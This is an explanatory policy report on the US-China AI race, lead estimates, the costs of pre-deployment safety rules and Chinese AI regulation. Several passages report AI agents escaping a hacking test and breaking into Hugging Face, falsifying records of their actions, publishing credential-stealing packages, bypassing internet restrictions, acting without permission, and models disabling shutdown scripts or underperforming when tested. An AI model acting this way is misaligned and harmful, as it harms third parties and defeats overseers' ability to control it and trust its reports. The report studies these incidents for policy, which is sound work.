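Most recent estimates put Chinese models between three and nine months behind American ones. The exact number matters when the lead is that small. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead would be far enough.

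Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications people build on those models, which may one day include weapons. The American lead is largest in compute, smaller in models and disputed in applications.

### Months between matching scores

The usual way to measure a lead in models is to take a Chinese model's test score and find the date when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better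 open-weight model appears. It also does not measure how long Moonshot will need to match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In a separate comparison covering only 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

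Others measure a single ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Tom's Hardware describes the result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Barry assessed a newer one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

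| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several benchmarks | 8 months |
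| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The choice of test explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the estimate from private tests is probably more accurate.

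Impressions of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, diverged widely. It beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed it was about six months behind, expecting it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

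Cyber results vary just as widely. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had outscored Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests in which the company Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model completed 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's. There the DeepSeek model completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27. CAISI had to base its preliminary cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it gave that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

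Leads are also hard to compare over time, whether they are measured in points or months. At the start of September, the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index. After Artificial Analysis changed the tests and Anthropic released a stronger model, the leader was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so a three-month lead now means a larger gap in scores than it did in 2023.

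Nearly all of these estimates use release dates, so they miss models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. OpenAI's published measurements, discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, include a further gain between GPT-6.2 and the company's next, unreleased model. The two-month addition is still a personal estimate, and outsiders know even less about unreleased Chinese models than about American ones.

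A testing rule that delayed releases would leave more of what companies can do out of public comparisons. Suppose Anthropic had delayed the release of Claude Fable 5.1 by 64 days, and no other company had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then have closed the public gap on the day its weights came out, and the press would have reported the end of the American lead. Yet Anthropic's engineers would have had the same model on the same date. The public gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule has ended a country's lead in capabilities.

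### Chips, users and armies

The lead in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Later estimates put the ratio between the two countries at nine or ten to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the ratio between the top American and Chinese companies at 16 to one, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimates vary partly because some compare countries and the last compares companies.

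Compute matters beyond training because a company with more chips can also run more experiments, serve more customers and reinvest what it earns. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this focus on hardware is outdated and that chips no longer decide who advances fastest. The narrow gap between models is some evidence for that view, although copying may also explain the gap.

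China's other supposed advantages, in electricity and talent, look limited. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power can't replace missing chips. Qian also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

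The strongest case for China concerns adoption. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, argues that the economic benefit goes to whoever spreads AI through industry first, and that China is probably ahead there. It cites more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Neither downloads nor revenue can settle who is ahead, because a free download brings in no revenue and may never lead to serious use.

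Military adoption is even harder to compare, because armies rarely publish what they use. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* explains why a small difference in models might matter more in military use than in business. If the side with the best model can break into any system that a weaker model defends, a modest lead could shift the balance of power. If AI helps defenders more, by finding and fixing flaws first, cyberwar will become less important. Someone who expects the first outcome has good reason to care about every month of the US lead.

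### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can, because its real advantage is a compute lead of several years rather than a research lead of a few months. The essay, written for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that slowing down is good for safety and examines the strategic downsides. "Pacing" here means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, while still selling and using AI. This would sacrifice more capability than a rule that only delays release.

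The argument starts from the nine-to-one ratio in compute between the United States and China, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. More chips allow more experiments at once and more AI systems working as researchers. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments can't begin until others finish and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Parrack estimates that the company's edge makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI, which is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87).

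An American company could use its compute advantage for safety. If it matched its Chinese rival's research compute, it would advance at the same speed and have about 71% of its own compute left. If it used twice as much as the rival for research, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule and still have 43% left for safety, security and customers. In Parrack's terms, the United States could slow down and keep increasing its lead.

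Parrack also argues that a slower pace might not delay progress overall, because avoiding setbacks would save time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its AI agents might have misbehaved on their systems. But this is mostly one company's experience, and a slower company may have accidents too.

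Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, as workers or as defenders against cyberattacks. If China used half its compute for research and American companies jointly matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15. Extra copies help most when the models are about equally good. They may not help much in the case Noahpinion describes, where the better model beats any number of weaker ones.

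The step from compute to speed is the least certain. If research were harder to run in parallel, so that speed rose only with the cube root of compute, the estimated speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. On the other hand, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models progress as a combination of AI labour and compute, in which adding labour can achieve only so much when compute is fixed. Chips provide the compute and also run the AI researchers who provide the labour, so a compute advantage should help whichever is scarce.

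A company that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival for a year adds almost 11 months to its lead, measured at the rival's pace. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, despite the American advantage in chips. Extra compute may speed up research more now that AI does a larger share of it, as Parrack expects. Compute may also give a fixed lead rather than a growing one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the pace of progress to the growth of compute, assuming that compute is the main bottleneck. If that is right, two countries whose compute grows at the same percentage rate will advance equally fast, and the country with more compute will stay ahead by a constant distance. Copying could also be cancelling out the American advantage.

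Parrack considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute while the United States could not.** This is a serious worry on 2025 figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, or 7–10% each on average, while RAND gave the whole of China 12%. A fully pooled Chinese project would have been slightly larger than the average American one. But it would have left no chips for Chinese businesses, and a project with half the country's compute would have been smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need parity, because it has enough chips to match a cluster of about 100,000, like the one xAI built in Memphis. That standard is rising fast. The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a trend that would make it about 16 times as large by the end of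 2026.
- **Export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.** If Chinese companies tripled their compute and American ones stood still, the company-level edge would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2, and the speed advantage to 8%. There would be little left to spend on safety, so the case for pacing depends on the chip advantage lasting.
- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** At 1.9 times China's speed, it could make up a two-month deficit in a little over two months. However, the 1.9 applies to equally capable AI, and a rival with better AI researchers would be harder to catch. The United States would also have to notice that it was behind, which is difficult if the better Chinese model is secret.

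Parrack's argument is strongest for modest slowdowns by a country that keeps its chip advantage and watches its rivals closely. It is weaker if progress suddenly accelerates.

### Copying, theft and open weights

A rival can also close the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model a very large number of questions or tasks, saves the answers, and adjusts its own model to reproduce them. This costs far less than discovering the same methods by trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies. A later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering.

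The Institute for Progress estimates that America's 16-to-one advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation lets China recover half of that lead, or 6.5 months. The evidence is thin and relies partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. China's researchers might also be more efficient, though ChinaTalk thinks this unlikely because companies with more compute can try more ideas. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following higher than 6.5 months. It prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, because followers also buy training data that has become cheaper and use methods that others have already proved.

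ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. A cap on research would reduce the lead more, though ChinaTalk expects it would probably not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

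Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to try to prevent distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. But copiers can still buy access from resellers who use foreign accounts, and they can train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an AI agent writes software, copiers can see its actions even if its reasoning is hidden, and they can check the resulting code by running it.

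Stealing a model's weights would be a quicker way to catch up, because the thief gets the whole model, even if it is unreleased. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that companies are not on track to protect themselves from a hostile state. The thief would still need chips to run the model and skill to improve on it. Slowing down would give companies more time to improve their security, but it would make them safer only if they used the time for that.

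Chinese companies can download American open-weight models, so they don't need to steal them. The best one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 with a score that closed models had reached 175 days earlier. Chinese open-weight models spread capabilities in the same way. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users, whatever limits the developers of closed models set.

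Deregulation would not stop any of these losses. Someone who wants to protect the lead therefore has reason to support some safety rules, such as a duty to secure model weights, rather than oppose them all. But slowing American development would still shrink the lead, because China would continue to make progress of its own, and a lead of only a few months leaves less room for delay.

Even a short lead can be useful if defenders get the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks. Mediafax reports on a paper that compared these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms without access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer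 comparison. Anthropic also chose the 13 itself, so they were not a random sample. Still, the benefit seems real, and it is largest in the months before attackers can get comparable open-weight models.

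## How much delay and money do pre-deployment requirements cost?

A pre-deployment requirement can burden a developer in four ways. The developer needs staff to run tests and write reports, uses compute for the tests, and loses sales while it holds back a finished model. If it also has to delay work on its next model, it loses progress. Only lost progress directly reduces a country's lead in capabilities, but the other three burdens can reduce it indirectly by taking people, chips and revenue away from research.

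Testing costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Delays, which ranged from about two weeks to four months in 2026, are a bigger concern. Their harm depends mostly on how much work engineers can get done in the meantime.

### Staff, tests and compute

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimated what the California and New York laws and a similar federal proposal would cost the largest developers. These rules require companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report bad results to the government. Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, together spend about $20 million a year, and assumed a company would spend $25 million doing the work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. On those figures, testing would add at most 0.1% to the training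 cost.

People who work at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for rules that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2% would cut the American advantage in compute from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures suggest, that reduction would slow research by about 1%, or less than four days a year.

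The 1% is an informal guess that treats delay as a sum of money and covers only light rules. Continuous monitoring of models inside the company is a much larger burden. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI began requiring automatic monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute that the monitored models use. If those models used half of a company's compute, monitoring would add 10% to its needs. By the same square-root rule, that would slow research by about 5%, or two and a half weeks a year.

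Staff can also cost more than their salaries, because people who are good at safety work could often be improving the models instead. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance in late 2026 and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### How long real delays have lasted

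On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public because two White House offices had asked it to. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners and that the government wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. OpenAI released the model publicly 13 days later, on 9 July.

OpenAI kept testing during the 13-day preview, and Altman said the company made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI still objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

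Anthropic has imposed longer delays on itself. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research projects continue and should recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones, except for safety work.

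Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The table compares these delays with leads of three and seven months, which are typical of recent estimates. Each percentage is the share of a lead that would disappear if all progress stopped during the delay, so it is an upper limit.

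| Delay | What had to wait | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | General release | 13 days | 14% | 6% |
| Anthropic's hold on new models | Use in capabilities research | 14 days per model | 15% | 7% |
| Anthropic's postponement | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 20% |
| Mythos | General release | About 4 months | More than all of it | 57% |

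Outsiders can't check most of these dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see the day training starts. But the newsletter accepts that the company did move some part of its schedule, because Anthropic told investors in its October listing documents that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not mean that investors were unworried about the cost.

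Voluntary delays are an imperfect guide to what a law would cost, because a company can choose to wait when waiting does it little harm, while a legal requirement might apply at a much worse time. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic accepts a short-term cost on some occasions but not others.

However, a company that slows down alone also loses ground to its American competitors. In August, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra, while Anthropic said it had no need to pause its own best models. This might put the two companies on different release schedules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A rule that binds every American developer removes most of that disadvantage and leaves only the loss of ground to foreign rivals.

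### When delays add up

Suppose a company produces two generations of models a year and has a foreign rival that no rule affects. Without any rule, both would advance at the same speed.

Suppose first that the government may review each model for 30 days, and the company hands it over while still preparing the launch. The review causes no delay if preparation takes at least another 30 days, but it delays the launch by 10 days if preparation takes only 20. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before the preview, and one outside tester said he had been using the model for months, so a 30-day review would often fit within the preparation period.

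If the 30 days start only when the model is ready to launch, the lead that customers see falls by one month, from three months to two or from seven to six. It doesn't fall further with later models, because work on them can continue during the wait.

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. Engineers can keep using the previous model during the hold, so they lose only the new model's extra speed. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast, a hold of *H* days delays research by *H* × (1 − 1/*r*) days. For example, if the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day hold causes a 30-day delay. Each later generation with the same speedup adds another 30 days.

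In the ranges below, the 90-day hold gives the low end for how long a lead lasts and the high end for days lost, and the 60-day hold gives the other end.

| Research speed with the new model | Lead lost each year | A 3-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 11–16 days | 5.5–8 years | 13–19 years |
| 40% faster | 34–51 days | 1.8–2.6 years | 4–6 years |
| Twice as fast | 60–90 days | 1–1.5 years | 2.3–3.5 years |
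| Research stops without it | 120–180 days | 6–9 months | 14–21 months |

The 40% row is probably the closest match for late 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If AI caused all of that doubling and two generations of models contributed equally, each made research about 40% faster. Anthropic's 14-day hold would then delay its research by about four days per model.

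That share is rising quickly, though. Between the spring and August of 2026, the proportion of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision grew from 1% to 26%, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). If new models greatly accelerate research, people have more reason to want time to study them, but the developer also loses more during an internal hold.

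The result also depends on both sides otherwise moving at the same speed. If Parrack is right that an American company's extra chips let it work 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the company could stop capabilities research for four months a year and still gain about three months on its rival. But the measured gap between the countries has not widened as that advantage would predict since 2023. Copying could also reduce the loss, because followers' progress then depends partly on the leader's.

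Delays that affect only releases can also accumulate if the company loses enough revenue to reduce its spending on chips. If it launches two models a year, each a month late, it spends two months of every year selling an older model than it otherwise could. Most customers will probably keep paying for the older model during that time, but some may switch to a competitor.

### What OpenAI's failures cost

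Too little testing can also cause delays. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Some falsified the records of their actions.

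In May, OpenAI agents had also flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Parrack lists other incidents from the same summer. Agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and collected US Census data using access keys they had found online. In Australia, they gained access to a New South Wales parks app and a non-public portal for Medicare statistics.

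After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also delayed Astra, which was not involved in the breach, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no dollar figure.

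In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes did tasks without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

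The pauses are fairly clear examples of delay caused by weak precautions. The cancelled release is harder to classify, because testing worked and OpenAI lost the model by applying a safety standard. Supporters of testing can say that this saved customers from an unreliable product, while opponents can fairly count the loss against the standard. Checking the model earlier in training might have avoided some of the wasted work.

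Even a fairly slow precaution can save time overall. A security check of the test environment that added three days to every large training run would do so if it prevented a three-week stoppage more than once in seven runs. The incidents of 2026 suggest this is plausible for OpenAI, but other companies may have had fewer accidents to prevent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused training, after a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

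The possible harm to outsiders is much larger. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that escaped control could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is one executive's forecast, not a measured risk. If testing cost the three leading American developers $25 million each per year, reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.075 percentage points would justify the expense. Including the cost of delay would raise the required reduction, perhaps by a lot.

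### Would rules have caught the failures?

A rule that applied only at release probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The model mainly responsible was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, also took part, even though the government had just asked for time to test it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's later tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, a review could have correctly approved the public version while the more dangerous version was running inside the company.

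A rule about internal use would have had a better chance of preventing this breach. It could require developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet and monitor every model that uses tools. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and did not cover all of them. A rule that required more hacking tests but not secure environments for them could make breaches more likely, because this one began during such a test.

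Reporting rules might have helped if the May incident had led OpenAI or a regulator to tighten security before July. But LawAI finds that California's law will often miss such events. For instance, the law requires reports on loss of control only when it causes death or injury, so an agent could escape and attack another company without a report being required. LawAI recommends requiring reports of cyberattacks by a model, and of any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows.

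Testing before release can still catch problems that matter to the public, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. There is also good reason to involve outside testers. OpenAI tested whether earlier models would attack decoy security systems when given very hard hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Four weeks after OpenAI announced this result, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The tests differed, so one result doesn't disprove the other, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have trusted the model too much.

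### Queues, uncertainty and small companies

Opponents of regulation can reply that a permanent system would cause longer delays than those measured so far. A government may respond quickly when it has one important model to review, but many could arrive at once. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If an agency reviewed them one at a time and spent 30 days on each, it would finish the fourth in mid-February, almost three months after Google had it ready. Models from other companies would have to wait behind these four.

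The agency could shorten the queue by hiring more testers or reviewing similar models together. The law could also let companies release their models after a set deadline, though some models would then reach the public before testing was complete. In the GPT-5.6 preview, the government reportedly approved access "customer by customer", which would be slow for a product with millions of users.

Companies also lose money when they don't know how long a review will take. If a review could take anywhere from two weeks to two months, a developer may have to allow for two months when it promises customers a launch date. The University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* describes the summer of 2026 as an uncertain period for American developers because the White House was asking for staggered releases before any voluntary framework existed. Clear rules with fixed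 deadlines might reduce this cost, since informal requests can leave companies less certain than a law would.

Small companies would struggle most with a fixed cost. A $25 million testing programme adds only 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but would add 25% to a $100 million one. The main state laws on frontier safety largely avoid this problem by focusing on the largest developers. Alexander worries more about laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess its effects every year. Some might never adopt AI because of the paperwork, and that loss would not appear in a comparison of training costs.

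Exempting small developers doesn't satisfy every critic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. An exemption spares a start-up the immediate cost, but a start-up that grew large enough to challenge the leaders would lose the exemption and have to meet requirements that its established competitors helped to design.

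## What safety rules do China and the European Union impose?

The competitiveness argument rests on the assumption that developers in rival countries escape the requirements a safety rule would place on American ones. This is only partly true of China. Chinese companies need government clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public, which American law does not generally require, but the regulator mostly checks the content of the chatbot's answers. The European Union has no developer that greatly worries American officials, but its rules matter here because they already bind American companies that sell in Europe.

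### China's rules at the end of 2026

China has no single AI law, and most of its documents on catastrophic risk are not yet binding.

| Measure | Status | What a developer must do | Who decides, and how fast | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI filing | Binding since 2023 | Test the service's answers and file before public launch | Internet regulator, no fixed deadline | Political and other content |
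| Labelling rules | Binding | Mark AI-generated content | No approval needed | Deception |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing specific | No approval needed | AI risk in general |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary, September 2026 | Follow its advice on testing and control | No approval needed | Content and catastrophic risk |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Not settled | Not settled | Agents that exceed their instructions |
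| Export registration | Binding since October 2026 | Register transfers of listed technology | Commerce ministry, before export | State security, intellectual property |
| Export licences | Draft | Get a licence to export the most capable models | Commerce ministry, promised to be immediate for open-source releases | State security, intellectual property |

The filing comes closest to pre-release approval. It applies to public services with "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilization capability", a phrase broad enough to cover any popular chatbot. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, a company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app, usually with a local office.

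Before filing, the developer tests its service against a standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The 2024 version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal data, would be familiar to an American tester, while others concern China's political system and history. The developer asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer must also show that the model refuses forbidden questions without refusing too many harmless ones. A model could pass all these tests and still be very good at hacking, because the score depends on its answers and not on what it can do with tools.

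The government's rules set no deadline for a decision on a filing. The regulator publishes running totals, which stood at 796 services at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and 988 at the end of June. The total grew by about 48 a month, so the process is not blocking the industry as a whole. But the totals include many minor services and don't show how long a leading model waited.

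China has enforced its rules. The regulator can take down a service that has not filed, and app stores must check compliance before they list a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Prosecutors have brought criminal charges against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content its AI generated.

Labelling is a lighter duty. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes deepfake rules that require providers to label synthetic content and verify users' real names. Labels may help viewers recognise fake videos, but they don't stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen.

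### Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

In official documents, Chinese officials express many of the same fears as American safety researchers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed badly when they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. This closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself and might advance faster than humans can control it.

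The same document makes innovation its first priority. It counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, since they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews points out that the document also covers threats to the state's ideological security, which have no counterpart in American documents.

Developers don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may use. The previous version, released in September 2025, wasn't binding either, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) suggested that version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

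China told developers in a May 2026 policy to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and it has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says this would be the first such standard in the world. If it requires tests for loss of control before release, the American claim that China has no comparable rule will be much weaker.

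Lawyers and analysts disagree about the amended Cybersecurity Law, whose new Article 20 says the state will strengthen AI risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Chambers calls it the "statutory bedrock" of Chinese AI governance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. Concordia seems right for now, because the article describes what the state will do, but regulators could later cite it as authority for stricter rules.

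It is also unclear how much of this comes from China's top leaders. In July 2026 Xi Jinping referred publicly to "loss of control" of AI, apparently for the first time. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, contributors doubted whether he meant the term as safety researchers do. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations at the same conference, regulators still focus mainly on politically sensitive content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or systems that escape control.

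### Licences for open weights

Until recently a Chinese company could publish a model's weights without asking anyone. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. Companies would need a licence to send a model's weights, source code or training methods abroad if the model meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train;
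- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, since the largest used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Four had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

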